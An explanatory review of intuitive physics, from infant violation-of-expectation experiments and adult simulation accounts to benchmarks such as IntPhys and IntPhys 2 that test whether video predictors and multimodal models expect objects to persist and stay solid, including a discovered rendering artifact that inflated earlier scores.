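# Intuitive physics and commonsense priors in learning agents: does human knowledge of objects make behaviour more robust and general?

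## What do people expect of everyday objects?

Intuitive physics is people's untaught, quick and approximate understanding of how everyday objects behave. It leads people to expect that a cup pushed past the edge of a table will fall, that a wall will stop a ball, and that the keys in a closed drawer are still there. Psychologists study how infants acquire this understanding and how adults use it. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, some artificial intelligence researchers want machines that reason about objects as people do, while others only care that a machine scores well on tests of physical reasoning.

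"Human expectation" here means what people predict or find surprising about objects, whether or not they are right. Suppose a ball rolls across a floor and disappears behind a screen. A prediction of where the ball will be one second later can be checked against the ball's actual position, while a prediction of where a person watching will think it is can only be checked against that person's answer. The two predictions usually agree, which makes them easy to confuse. But if the ball shot out of a curved tube just before it reached the screen, it will travel in a straight line, and many people will expect it to keep curving. No single prediction can then be right about both the ball and those people.

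### The principles

Most tests of intuitive physics, on babies or on machines, draw on a short list of expectations.

| Principle | What people expect | An event that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Permanence | An object goes on existing when nobody can see it | A ball rolls behind a screen, the screen lifts, and nothing is there |
| Continuity | An object moves along a path with no gaps | A ball vanishes behind one screen and emerges from another without crossing the space between |
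| Solidity | Two objects never fill the same place at the same time | A ball rolls through a wall |
| Unchanging properties | An object keeps its size, shape and colour while out of view | A red ball goes behind a screen and a blue one comes out |
| Support | An object with nothing beneath it falls | A hand lets go of a box in midair and the box stays put |
| Gravity | A falling object speeds up, and one dropped from a moving carrier curves downward | A dropped ball drifts down at a constant speed |

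The wording for continuity and solidity follows *Early knowledge of object motion* (Spelke et al., 1994), which treats both as constraints on paths. One object's path has no gaps, and two objects' paths never cross at the same moment. *Object individuation in young infants* (Wilcox and Baillargeon, 1998) describes tests of whether infants think a hidden object still exists, still has its properties, and still obeys the regularities that govern visible things. A learner could have the first belief without the others. For example, it might expect an object behind the screen without expecting it to have any particular properties.

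### How infants came to be the test case

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, whose theory dominated research on early childhood for much of the twentieth century, thought that young infants lack even object permanence. He observed that before about nine months, babies don't try to lift a cloth covering a toy, though they can lift cloths and grasp toys. Later, if a ball rolls behind a cushion, they pull the cushion aside or grope behind it. Piaget concluded that, for younger infants, an object stops existing each time it disappears and is created again each time it reappears. Critics, among them the psychologist T. G. R. Bower, pointed out that the task requires two coordinated actions, one on the cover and one on the toy. A baby might know where the toy is and still be unable to combine the actions.

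Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985), in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, built a test that required infants only to look. They sat 21 infants, on average five months and twelve days old, in front of a small stage with a wooden screen hinged to its floor. The screen swung through 180 degrees and back, like a drawbridge, until the infant's looking time had fallen by at least half. Psychologists call this decline habituation. The experimenters then stood a yellow box in the screen's path. In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box, stopped against it at 120 degrees and came back. In the impossible event, the screen rose, hid the box and continued through the full 180 degrees, and the box was there again when the screen swung back. The experimenters created this illusion with a one-way mirror and a second, identical stage.

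The infants had just tired of the long swing, so an infant who forgot about the box should have looked longer at the short one, which was new. Instead, the infants looked longer at the long swing, which the box should have made impossible, on all three pairs of test trials. Baillargeon and colleagues then ran a control with 22 other infants, placing the box off to the side, where neither swing could hit it. The overall preference for the long swing disappeared, although infants who saw the long swing first still looked longer at it on the first pair. The researchers concluded that five-month-olds believe a hidden box continues to exist in its place and expect it to stop the screen.

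This was the beginning of the violation-of-expectation method, which compares the surprise caused by a possible event and by a matched impossible one. *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm* (Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon, 2024) traces the method's spread over more than 35 years. In one experiment it describes, a gloved hand released a box either on a platform or in the air beside it, and the box stayed where it was. Infants of four and a half months looked longer at the floating box, but not when the hand kept hold of it. In another, a tall rabbit passed behind a screen with a window in its upper half and failed to appear in the window. Infants of five and a half months looked longer at this than at the same event with a rabbit too short to reach the window. The difference disappeared if they had first seen two tall rabbits, one on each side of the screen, which suggested that no rabbit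 had to pass the window. It is hard to explain that change by a mere preference for certain sights.

### What does longer looking mean?

Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, had a duller explanation for the drawbridge. Infants do not always prefer what is new. If they have not finished taking a scene in, they often prefer to see more of it. Bogartz and colleagues wrote the possibilities down as a sum:

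looking time = L ± CS ± CB ± P

L is the infant's general level of looking. CS is the effect of a change in the screen's swing, added if the swing differs from the one in habituation and subtracted if it is the same. CB does the same job for the presence of the block (their name for the box). P is surprise at impossibility, added for an impossible event and subtracted for a possible one. In the 1985 experiment the infants had habituated to the long swing with no block, so the model gives:

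- impossible event: L − CS + CB + P
- possible event: L + CS + CB − P
- difference: 2P − 2CS

Infants would look longer at the impossible event if P is positive, meaning the event surprised them. They would also look longer if P is zero and CS is negative, meaning they knew nothing about boxes and wanted another look at the familiar swing. The two test events alone cannot distinguish these explanations.

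Bogartz and colleagues habituated three groups of twelve infants, each to a different event, then tested every infant on all three events and a fourth. Looking times depended on how the test event related to the habituation event, and whether the test event was impossible made no difference. In a second experiment, with 52 infants, those who had seen fewer familiarization trials were more likely to prefer the familiar swing, as the explanation requires.

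The 1985 control is hard for this account to explain. The long swing was still the familiar one when the box was to the side, so infants who preferred the familiar should have looked longer at it there too, but overall they did not. Perhaps the position of the box changes how quickly infants take in the scene. But groups this small provide only weak evidence for choosing between the theories.

*Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues, 2024) pooled 76 studies of 1,899 infants aged three to twelve months, covering expectations about both objects and people. Infants looked about 2.1 seconds longer at unexpected events than at expected ones, and about 1.7 seconds longer at events that merely looked new than at the last habituation event. The standardized effects were small (0.29 and 0.24) and did not differ reliably from each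 other, but different factors predicted them. The response to unexpected events was weaker in studies of older infants, while the response to new sights was stronger after full habituation. If surprise were only a response to visual novelty, the same factors should have predicted both. The size of the effect for unexpected events is somewhat uncertain, because one statistical check found signs that unfavourable studies were missing and another did not.

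A reliable effect still leaves open what the infant expected. Paulus (2022), in *Should infant psychology rely on the violation-of-expectation method?*, argues that the field should drop the method because researchers cannot control for all of the scenes' many features, and because each step from "looked longer" to "knows that objects are solid" needs its own assumption. Stahl and Kibbe (2022) defend it as an important tool for infant research. Margoni and colleagues also defend the method, and say that their review is not neutral, but they agree that researchers should rule out simpler explanations before crediting an infant with an expectation.

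Measures other than looking time give mixed results. Dunn and Bremner (2016), in *Investigating looking and social looking measures*, showed six-month-olds either a new object or a covert switch of one object for another. Total looking time rose in both cases and did not distinguish them, but glances toward other people (social looking) rose more for the switch. In the *Pupillometric VoE paradigm* experiments, which used pupil widening as the sign of surprise, 18-month-olds reacted when a hidden object was not as it should be and 10-month-olds did not. The 10-month-olds' failure to react is a real problem for the claim that the drawbridge result proves five-month-olds routinely keep track of hidden objects, but less of one for the claim that younger infants can do so under favourable conditions.

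### Innate or learned?

Core knowledge is the hypothesis that a few principles about objects, places, number and agents appear very early in life and underlie later learning. Its supporters cite how early this knowledge appears. Stahl and Feigenson (2017), in *Expectancy violations promote learning in young children*, note that researchers can sometimes observe it in newborns. Spelke and colleagues contrast this hypothesis with a rival they call "knowledge in action", the view that children come to understand objects by interacting with them.

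The principles may not all have the same origin. Kim and Spelke (1992), in *Infants' Sensitivity to Effects of Gravity on Visible Object Motion*, report that sensitivity to some effects of gravity appears to develop during infancy, so it may depend on experience even if permanence or solidity requires little. As Margoni and colleagues note, looking times cannot settle the question, because they can show that a four-month-old has an expectation but reveal almost nothing about how the infant acquired it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists the question as open for both humans and other animals.

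### How adults predict

One account of adult intuitive physics is that people run a rough simulation in their heads. Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013), in *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*, compare the mechanism to the physics engine in a video game. In their model, the mind uses vision to build a three-dimensional layout of separate objects with shapes and masses. Because vision is uncertain, it samples several slightly different versions of that layout. It simulates each version in small time steps under approximate rules for gravity, friction and collision, then combines the outcomes. To judge whether a tower will fall, for example, it averages the share of blocks that fell in each run.

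Battaglia and colleagues showed 13 people 60 towers of ten blocks each and asked them to rate, from 1 to 7, whether each would fall. Their judgements matched the true outcome only 66% of the time. The noisy simulation's answers had a correlation of 0.92 with people's average ratings, compared with 0.64 for an exact simulation, which had no uncertainty about where the blocks were and no stray forces. One tower was so delicately balanced that it stood, but both people's ratings and the noisy simulation placed it among the least stable, since nearly every tower that differs slightly from it falls.

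Battaglia and colleagues fitted the model's two noise settings to those same ratings, so the 0.92 correlation slightly overstates the model's accuracy. The fitted settings were a position error of about a fifth of a block's shorter side and a nudge about as strong as a light tap. They kept these settings fixed when they asked ten people which way a tower would fall, and the average answers were within 45 degrees of the model's for 89% of the towers. The spread in individual answers suggested that a person runs about three to seven simulations before deciding.

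The other account is that people use heuristics. With a rule such as "if it's tall, it'll fall", they can judge the outcome from a visible feature without imagining any motion. Such rules are quick and take little mental effort, but they fail outside a narrow range of cases. Battaglia and colleagues compared combinations of such features (the number, positions and heights of the blocks) with their simulation, and the features predicted people's answers less accurately in every experiment. A richer set of features might do better. *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* adds that reasoning by rules could be as flexible as simulation if the rules covered physical behaviour in general rather than one scenario at a time. Several current theories combine the two accounts, and Battaglia and colleagues found signs that people fall back on heuristics when a simulation would take too long.

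### Where people go wrong

The best-known error is to expect a ball leaving a curved tube to keep curving. With no sideways force on it, the ball goes straight. Michael McCloskey, Alfonso Caramazza and Bert Green of Johns Hopkins University asked students to draw the ball's path. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Naive physics*, 33% drew a curve for a C-shaped tube and 51% for a spiral one, and 30% expected a ball whirled on a string to follow a curved path after the string snapped. Many of these students had taken physics courses. McCloskey and Caramazza thought the students held something like the medieval theory of impetus, in which a moving body carries a push inside it that gradually runs out.

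A thrown ball starts to lose speed as soon as it leaves the hand, unless it is thrown downward. Hecht and Bertamini (2000) found that up to half of their participants believed the ball goes on accelerating after release.

People's judgments of how objects move depend on how the problem is presented. Kaiser, Proffitt and Anderson (1985), in *Judgments of natural and anomalous trajectories*, used the curved tube and found that adults identified the correct path more readily when they watched the ball move than when they saw still pictures. Kaiser, McCloskey and Proffitt (1986), in *Development of intuitive theories of motion*, found that preschoolers did as well as college students, while school-aged children did worse. *Different Physical Intuitions Between Tasks, Not Domains* attributes the inconsistency to the task rather than the physical principle involved. For example, people stack dishes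 in elaborate arrangements but cannot explain how gravity works in a basic case. Even with animations, Hecht and Bertamini's participants made the same mistake when the ball left the hand at a shallow angle. Training data based on human expectations will therefore include some of these errors, and how many depends on whether people saw a drawing or a moving ball.

### Terms from machine learning

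In machine learning, an agent is a system that observes a situation and chooses actions that change it, such as a program that plays a video game or controls a robot arm. In reinforcement learning, the agent receives a numerical reward when things go well and adjusts its behaviour by trial and error to collect more. A prior is whatever a learner brings to a task before seeing the task's data, whether the designers built it in or the learner picked it up earlier. Expecting a ball to still exist behind a screen is a prior, and so is the harmful expectation that it will curve when it leaves a tube.

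A dynamics model predicts the next state of objects from their present state and any action by the agent. A world model is a learned model of how an environment changes, which the agent can use to predict and plan. The simulation that Battaglia and colleagues attribute to people also predicts what objects will do, but its physics came from existing simulation software, the Open Dynamics Engine, rather than from learning. A model trained on enough examples of rolling balls may predict their motion accurately without a built-in rule that objects persist, so experiments must test whether human-like priors add anything. Some of those experiments borrow the method used with infants, but measure a model's prediction error instead of looking time.

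Robustness means maintaining performance when the appearance, layout or other details of a known task change. Transfer means using what was learned in some situations to do better in different ones. A robot that has learned to fetch a red ball from behind a screen is robust if it still succeeds with a green ball, in dim light, or with a wider screen. It shows transfer if that training also helps it learn more quickly to get a spoon out of a closed drawer.

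## How can one test whether a machine has such expectations?

The violation-of-expectation test can be applied to machines by measuring prediction error instead of looking time. The machine is usually a video predictor, a network that learns from unlabelled footage to predict hidden or future parts of a video. A large error, like a long look, can have causes unrelated to physics.

### From looking time to prediction error

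A test on one pair of videos goes like this:

1. The researchers make two videos that begin identically and then part. In one, a ball rolls behind a screen, the screen falls, and the ball is there. In the other, the screen falls and the ball has gone.
2. The network receives the opening frames and predicts the rest. Some networks predict pixels. V-JEPA, a family of video predictors from Meta, instead predicts the internal code (a long list of numbers) into which the network would convert the coming frames.
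3. A program compares the prediction with what the video goes on to show, and records the average difference as the error, E. For a long video it repeats this over short overlapping windows, typically of 16 to 32 frames, and averages the results.
4. The program computes S = E(impossible) − E(possible). If S is positive, the impossible video was harder to predict, and the pair counts as correct.

Accuracy is the share of pairs with a positive S, so random guessing would score 50%. Researchers often call E a surprise score, but that name is an interpretation that not everyone accepts.

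One pair proves little, because a network's error might simply be larger for an empty stage than for a stage with a ball on it. The usual remedy is a set of four clips. Here is one such set, with invented errors:

| Clip | What happens | Possible? | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A ball rolls behind the screen; the screen falls; the ball is there | Yes | 0.42 |
| B | A ball rolls behind the screen; the screen falls; nothing is there | No | 0.47 |
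| C | Nothing rolls; the screen falls; nothing is there | Yes | 0.38 |
| D | Nothing rolls; the screen falls; a ball is there | No | 0.35 |

For the first pair, S = 0.47 − 0.42 = +0.05, which is correct. For the second, S = 0.35 − 0.38 = −0.03, which is wrong. Accuracy is 50%, as it should be, because these errors reflect only difficulty with empty stages. Each ending appears once as the possible outcome and once as the impossible one, so a bias toward either ending helps on one pair and hurts on the other.

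The result also depends on the scoring rule. The official IntPhys score compares a scene's two impossible clips with its two possible ones. The set above passes, since 0.47 + 0.35 is slightly more than 0.42 + 0.38. A third rule classifies each clip separately, as impossible if E exceeds a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 0.40, clips A and B would be classified as impossible and C and D as possible, which is correct for two of the four. This rule is the hardest to satisfy, because some videos are harder to predict than others for ordinary reasons. It is also the closest to real use, where there is no matched clip for comparison.

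A model that guesses at random can also score above 50% by luck. On N pairs, its score will fall within about 98/√N percentage points of 50% in 19 out of 20 tests. That margin is about 1 point for the 6,480 pairs of the original IntPhys and about 4 points for the 506 pairs in the main part of its successor.

### IntPhys and IntPhys 2

Riochet and colleagues released IntPhys in 2018 as a benchmark, a standard test for comparing systems. Its scenes are simple animations of objects and screens that cover permanence, continuity and the expectation that an object keeps its shape. By 2025, V-JEPA had scored 98.3% on it, which seemed to leave little room for improvement. Garrido (2025) took results of this kind, on IntPhys and two other benchmarks, as evidence that a network can learn intuitive physics just by predicting video.

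*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version of IntPhys, with 1,416 videos of about ten seconds each, made with Unreal Engine, a program for building video games. The videos test permanence, immutability (an object keeps its shape and structure), continuity and solidity. They all rely on something going out of view, either because an obstacle hides it or because the camera turns away and back.

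The videos come in sets of four, like the invented set above. In one set, a silver ball rolls down a path. If a brick obstacle blocks the path, the ball should hit it and change course, and carrying straight on is impossible. If the path is clear, the ball should carry straight on, and veering off as if it had hit something is impossible.

The main part contains 1,012 of the videos, in three levels of difficulty, from plain settings with colourful shapes to crowded ones with realistic objects. Another 344 are held out. Meta keeps their answers private, so developers have to submit their model's answers to its *Leaderboard* to get a score. Another 60 are for calibration.

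Bordes and colleagues had three people rate each video from 1 (completely implausible) to 4 (very plausible). The raters first watched ten videos in which everything behaved normally, and nobody rated more than 96. The majority verdict was right for 96.4% of the main videos and 92.4% of the held-out ones. For these four principles, then, people's expectations closely match what is physically possible, so the benchmark can't distinguish a model of physics from a model of human expectation. A test that distinguishes them would need cases where many people are wrong, such as the ball leaving the curved tube.

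The models did far worse:

| Accuracy (%) | IntPhys 2, main | IntPhys 2, held-out | Original IntPhys |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.4 | 92.4 | – |
| V-JEPA 2 | 57.5 | 56.4 | 87.2 |
| V-JEPA | 53.8 | 54.7 | 98.3 |
| VideoMAEv2 (predicts pixels) | 53.8 | 53.5 | 59.4 |
| Cosmos (predicts a compressed image code) | 49.4 | 48.8 | 85.4 |

Even these figures are too high, because Bordes and colleagues ran most models about a dozen times with different settings and reported the run that scored best on the main videos. This raises a score that is really about 50%. In *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics*, Villar-Corrales, Rust and colleagues (2026) instead chose the settings for the same size of V-JEPA 2 on the calibration videos. It scored 53.8% on the main videos, which is within the range expected from random guessing.

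Limited memory could explain some of these results. If a ball stays hidden for longer than the window of frames the network can process, the network has no record of the ball, and this looks the same as a missing expectation. Researchers can feed in fewer frames per second to cover more time, but then the motion becomes jerky. Limited memory can't explain all of the results, though. AVJ-WM, a world model built by Villar-Corrales and colleagues, takes in up to 64 seconds of context and still scored 49.0%.

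InfLevel-Lab, another violation-of-expectation benchmark, tests continuity, solidity and gravity, and keeps objects out of view for longer than the original IntPhys. Villar-Corrales and colleagues found that V-JEPA 2.1, a later version of V-JEPA, scored 80.6% on continuity, but every model they ran scored at chance on solidity and gravity. Averaging over the three principles would hide this difference.

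### Asking a model directly

Multimodal models, which take in text, images and video, can answer questions, so researchers can test them without measuring prediction error. Bordes and colleagues told these models that the videos came from a simulator and asked them to judge the events, not the quality of the rendering. They tried several prompts and numbers of frames and kept each model's best result. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 55.6% on the main videos and 64.4% on the easy ones.

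Multimodal models have improved a great deal since then. Villar-Corrales and colleagues cite IntPhys 2 scores of 77.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 74.6% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, taken from the AI Dashboard of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. The Center runs the tests itself, according to its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, so the two scores are comparable with each other. They are less comparable with the 2025 scores, since changing the prompt or the number of frames can affect the result, but a rise of about 20 points is too large to be explained by prompting alone.

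These scores also come from the harder format, in which a model judges one clip without seeing its twin. The gap between models and people is 15 to 19 points, depending on whether the human score comes from the held-out or the main videos. Video predictors, which did well on the original IntPhys, perform at chance on IntPhys 2 even when they get both clips of the pair.

A correct "no" does not show how the model arrived at it. Results on IntPhys-X, a benchmark that Villar-Corrales and colleagues built themselves, give some reason for caution. Each item gives the model something to see or hear and two options in the other sense, only one of which comes from the same event. When matching materials to the sounds they make, Gemini 4 Argon scored 79.0% on real recordings but 58.5% on synthetic pairs that differed only in material. The researchers suspect that the model recalls how familiar objects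 usually sound instead of working out the material from the evidence.

The hardest task is a version of the cups-and-ball game. A context passage links unfamiliar sounds to movements of the cups, and the model then has to work out from sounds alone where the ball ended up. People were right 84.4% of the time. Gemini 4 Argon scored 50.8%, and no model beat chance. The task is close to a pure test of object permanence, but the model also has to learn what the sounds mean, which could explain some of the failure. This is probably not the only obstacle, because Argon did better (66.1% and 60.9%) on two tasks that also required linking sounds to events but not tracking the order of the moves.

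### A flaw in the original videos

IntPhys produced its impossible clips by editing. In the table of four clips above, clip B would be the first half of A joined to the second half of C. As a result, every impossible clip contains a cut and no possible clip does. The four-clip design cancels a bias toward one ending or the other, but it does not control for a trace that appears only in the impossible clips.

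Villar-Corrales and colleagues found such a trace. Each rendered video has a faint random grain, one or two grey levels out of 255, which differs between renders and so changes at the cut. In clips with a screen, this happens seconds before the screen falls, when nothing impossible is visible yet.

To test how well the trace alone identifies the impossible clip, they wrote a detector that does not model objects, motion or physics. For each pair, it finds the first frame where the two clips differ and picks the clip whose static background changes more at that frame as the impossible one. It was right on 99.8% of the 6,480 pairs. In the 12 pairs it got wrong, the clips were identical or differed only in the last four frames.

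They then rebuilt the benchmark as IntPhys v1.1. Wherever a pixel in an impossible clip was within three grey levels of the same pixel in its possible twin, they replaced it with the twin's pixel. The image grain is now continuous across the cut, and the two clips differ only in the physical event.

| Accuracy over pairs (%) | IntPhys | IntPhys v1.1 | IntPhys 2, main |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grain detector | 99.8 | – | – |
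| AVJ-WM | 99.4 | 70.8 | 49.0 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 (size G) | 92.4 | 64.6 | 47.2 |
| V-JEPA 2 (size H) | 87.3 | 69.4 | 53.8 |
| V-JEPA 2 (size g) | 64.3 | 64.7 | 51.8 |

Most scores fell by 18 to 29 points, including that of the researchers' own model. The last row is a useful check, because that network had not benefited from the grain and its score did not fall when the grain was removed. Villar-Corrales and colleagues conclude that scores on the original release largely measure sensitivity to the cut, and that only v1.1 scores should be treated as evidence about physics.

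They don't conclude that the networks learned nothing. A score of 70.8% over 6,480 pairs is far above chance. On the rebuilt benchmark, V-JEPA 2 (size H) scores 83.4% on continuity, 72.2% on permanence and 52.6% on unchanging shape, so the remaining ability is real but uneven. They did not run the first V-JEPA on the rebuilt videos, so the study has no corrected score to compare with Garrido's near-perfect result on IntPhys.

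### Where in the video does the error fall?

Even with clean videos, a single average can mislead. Suppose a network predicts 784 small patches of video, and the impossible event occupies 20 of them. On those 20 the error is 0.07 higher for the impossible clip, as it should be. On the other 764 patches the error happens to be 0.003 lower. The average difference is

(20 × 0.07 − 764 × 0.003) / 784 ≈ −0.001

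and the pair counts as wrong, though the network's prediction failed in exactly the right place. The opposite can happen as well, and a pair can count as correct because of some difference in a corner where nothing impossible took place.

Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, tested how often this occurs. For each pair of videos, they marked the first frame in which the relevant object looked different between the two and, from that frame on, the patches where it differed. They then computed S in three ways: over everything the network predicted, over only the period of the violation, and over only the marked patches. They did this for four V-JEPA networks, including one they had trained on footage from cameras worn by small children. The videos came from the original IntPhys and from Physical Concepts, the test set for the PLATO model.

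They give an example of each kind of conflict. In one pair, S was +0.0691 in the marked patches and −0.0169 overall. In another it was −0.0318 in the marked patches and +0.0007 overall, so the network got credit for an error that fell in the wrong place. For all 150 pairs of Physical Concepts, and an early stage of the network trained on children's footage, the counts were:

- correct by both measures: 47
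- correct only in the marked patches: 24
- correct only overall: 19
- correct by neither: 60

The two measures therefore disagree on 43 pairs out of 150, or 28.7%.

I would not lean hard on that number, is what a careful reader might conclude from the same counts.

At that stage the network was right on 66 pairs overall and on 71 in the marked patches, both slightly under half. Two measures that are both near chance will often disagree. Agreement between them fell to about 59% at one point in training and was back at about 89% by the end, roughly where it had been before training began. High agreement alone therefore doesn't show that a network has learned anything.

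Comparing fully trained networks is more informative. A V-JEPA trained on another set of children's footage scored about 80% on continuity in Physical Concepts by the overall measure but 54% in the marked patches, so most of its apparent grasp of continuity came from something other than the violation. A larger network, trained on about two million internet videos, scored higher in the marked patches, at about 73% compared with 68% overall. Xu and Cai still consider the overall score useful. They offer the local one as a complement and note that it does not always give better results.

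A further problem is that, in one of their pairs from IntPhys, three of the four networks had a larger error for the *possible* event in the patches where the violation took place. Xu and Cai suggest, without having tested it, that this happens because the object moves in the possible video and is absent from the impossible one, and motion is harder to predict than stillness.

### Does the error measure surprise?

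Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, designed an experiment to separate the effect of physical impossibility from the effect of the kind of motion. They rendered a sphere falling toward either a solid platform or an opening, and in each case it either stops at the height of the platform or keeps falling. Stopping is possible only with the platform, and falling further is possible only with the opening. They gave V-JEPA 2 the first 12 of 48 frames in 256 arrangements. They then measured its latent prediction error on the remaining frames, which is the error in the network's internal code.

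The error was larger when the sphere stopped than when it fell, both over the opening and on the platform. This looks correct over the opening, where stopping is impossible, but on the platform the error should have been larger for falling. Since the network makes the same prediction for both endings in a given setting, the result means that its prediction was closer to a falling sphere even when a solid platform was in the way.

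This network would score about 50% on a test over pairs, because a bias toward one kind of motion gets one pair right and the other wrong. The four-clip design exists to cancel such biases. The finding therefore can't explain why networks score above chance on IntPhys v1.1, but it seriously weakens the case for using prediction error on single videos. Hristov and colleagues set one threshold on separate scenes and applied it to the new ones. Its accuracy, averaged over possible and impossible clips, was 80.7% over the opening and 27.1% on the platform, or 53.9% overall. It flagged about 69% of the possible clips as impossible, including every sphere that came to rest on the platform.

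Appearance affects the error too. On videos from Physion++, a set of simulated physical interactions, shifting the colours throughout a clip lowered the error, and a clip that repeated a single frame had a higher average error than the original. The second result is odd if the error measures surprise, because nothing moves in a repeated frame. Hristov and colleagues limit this result to their way of computing the score, in which the network's encoder processes the whole clip, including the part the network has to predict.

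They accept that the network holds some physical information. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activations, on V-JEPA 2's activations for IntPhys 2 videos. The probes told possible events from impossible ones 57.9% of the time, against 49.2% for VideoMAE2, which learns by reconstructing pixels. On videos with unaltered colours, V-JEPA 2's figure was 54.8%, and its lead over simple pixel statistics was uncertain. Probes identified which of four colour treatments a video had received 97.7% of the time. They also found that three world models that take actions as input made larger prediction errors when given the wrong action, so prediction error does respond to something that matters to an agent. Whether a system can use such knowledge to act needs separate tests.

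### Testing video generators

Programs that generate video from a text prompt often have no way to continue a given clip, so step 2 of the procedure fails. Yuan, Pizzati and colleagues (2025), in *LikePhys*, found a way round this for diffusion models, which learn to generate video by removing noise from it. They take a valid and an invalid video, add the same noise to both, and have the model predict the noise. The error in that prediction, the denoising loss, is a rough stand-in for how improbable the video is according to the model. A lower loss on the valid video counts as correct. Their measure, Plausibility Preference Error, is the share of valid–invalid pairs in which

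loss(valid) ≥ loss(invalid)

averaged over ten variations of each scene, so lower is better and 50% is chance.

Their twelve scenes range from colliding balls to waving cloth, pouring liquid and moving shadows. Among the twelve generators they tested, the average error ranged from 43.6% for Hunyuan T2V to 60.8% for AnimateDiff. Errors on single scenes varied far more: one model had an error of 13.3% on a swinging pendulum, and another had 84.4% on an object striking a pyramid. An error of 84% is a strong preference for the invalid videos, which ignorance of physics alone would not produce, so something else in the clips must be lowering the loss. Yuan and colleagues keep the camera, lighting, textures and shapes the same within each variation, but they don't swap the roles of the clips as IntPhys does, so a bias toward a certain kind of motion would not cancel out.

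Yuan and colleagues find that their measure matches people's preferences about the physics of generated videos more closely than existing automatic evaluators do, which supports using it to rank generators. However, this comparison relies on people's judgements of what is plausible, which may be less reliable for cloth and liquids than for a ball behind a screen.

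## Does designing a predictor around objects help it learn how they behave?

An object-centric model represents a scene as separate objects with properties. Most of the networks in the tests above are not designed this way. V-JEPA, for example, divides video into small patches, and a single patch may contain part of a ball, part of a wall and some floor. If the network comes to treat the ball as one thing, it has learned to do so from footage. A designer can instead build in the division into objects, and also the laws by which objects move. Researchers have argued for a decade about whether this is a good idea.

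### The case for structure and the case against

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) made the best-known case for designing a predictor around objects. They use "start-up software" to mean the abilities that children have early and that later learning draws on. Infants track objects and discount impossible paths, so a child who meets a new task already knows roughly how the things in it will move.

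Lake and colleagues give PhysNet as a contrasting example. Facebook researchers trained this network to judge whether a tower of blocks would fall. It matched people on images of real towers and beat them on synthetic ones, but it needed between 100,000 and 200,000 training scenes to learn that one judgement, for towers of two to four cubes. A person can also say what would happen if someone glued two of the blocks together or jostled the table, without further practice. Lake and colleagues think this flexibility comes from simulating objects, as in Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum's account of adult prediction.

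They would also accept a network that learned this knowledge from experience instead of having it built in by designers. To test for it, they proposed training a network on balls bouncing in a box, then changing the number and shape of the balls and the size and tilt of the box. If the network has learned something like Newton's mechanics, it should still predict their motion.

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, uses the history of AI to argue against building in human knowledge. Chess researchers tried to encode human understanding of the game, but a program that relied on massive search beat the world champion. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later, and in speech recognition and computer vision. Each time, built-in knowledge helped at first, but then progress stalled and a general method that could use more computation overtook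 it. Sutton advises building in only methods that let a machine make discoveries, and he names "objects" among the things to leave out.

Sutton allows one exception. He notes that modern vision networks keep convolution, which applies the same filter at every position in an image, on the assumption that a pattern means much the same wherever it appears. That assumption is also knowledge about the world, though very general, so the dispute is about how much to build in. Sutton's claim concerns the long run, so an experiment in which a structured model wins with one amount of data does not refute it. The useful evidence is how the structured model's advantage changes as data and computation grow.

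### ADEPT: the physics comes ready-made

Smith, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling Expectation Violation in Intuitive Physics with Coarse Probabilistic Object Representations*, installed most of the start-up software by hand. Their system, ADEPT, has a trained part that finds objects and a physics engine that needs no training. It works through a video frame by frame:

1. **Parse.** One network outlines each object, and another estimates its position, velocity, rotation and size. ADEPT ignores finer details of shape. Every object becomes either a large thin slab, which usually serves as a screen, or an ellipsoid, so a toy rabbit turns into something like an egg.
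2. **Predict.** ADEPT keeps many hypotheses about the scene, called particles. Each is a full list of objects, including those out of view. A physics engine with some randomness moves every particle forward one step. With very low probability it also makes an object appear, vanish or change velocity for no reason.
3. **Compare.** For each particle, ADEPT measures how well the predicted outlines overlap with those in the new frame. It makes allowance for objects that a screen would hide.
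4. **Reweight.** Particles that fit the frame gain weight, and those that fit badly tend to drop out.

This procedure is a particle filter. The random rule in step 2 looks odd in a model of physics, but without it every particle would give an impossible event almost no chance, and ADEPT would have no sensible hypothesis from which to carry on. Surprise at a given moment is the improbability of the new frame:

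surprise = −log Σ (weight of particle × fit of particle to the frame)

The score for a whole video is the surprise at its most surprising moment.

The drawbridge experiment of 1985 is one of ADEPT's test scenes, and a few invented numbers show how the filter handles it. Suppose ADEPT has 100 particles of equal weight once the rising screen has hidden the box. In 99 of them the box is still there. In the last one, the random rule has removed it. If the screen stops against the box, the frame fits the 99 particles well (0.8) and the last one badly (0.001):

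(99 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.001) / 100 ≈ 0.79, so surprise ≈ 0.2

If the screen goes all the way down, only the particle without a box fits:

(99 × 0.001 + 1 × 0.8) / 100 ≈ 0.009, so surprise ≈ 4.7

After reweighting, the particle without a box holds 89% of the total weight, so ADEPT's best estimate is that the box is gone. Then the screen swings back and reveals the box, which is again improbable. In Smith and colleagues' plot for a real scene of this kind, with a yellow cube as the box, surprise spikes twice.

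ADEPT's object-finding part was trained on 1,000 videos without collisions or impossible events. ADEPT was then tested on 1,512 videos in eight scenarios, with objects that had not appeared in training. It rated the impossible video as more surprising in 83% of pairs where an object vanished behind a screen, while three networks without explicit objects scored about 50% on these pairs. ADEPT was the only model to beat chance in all eight scenarios, although another model scored higher on the full drawbridge scene (84% against 73%).

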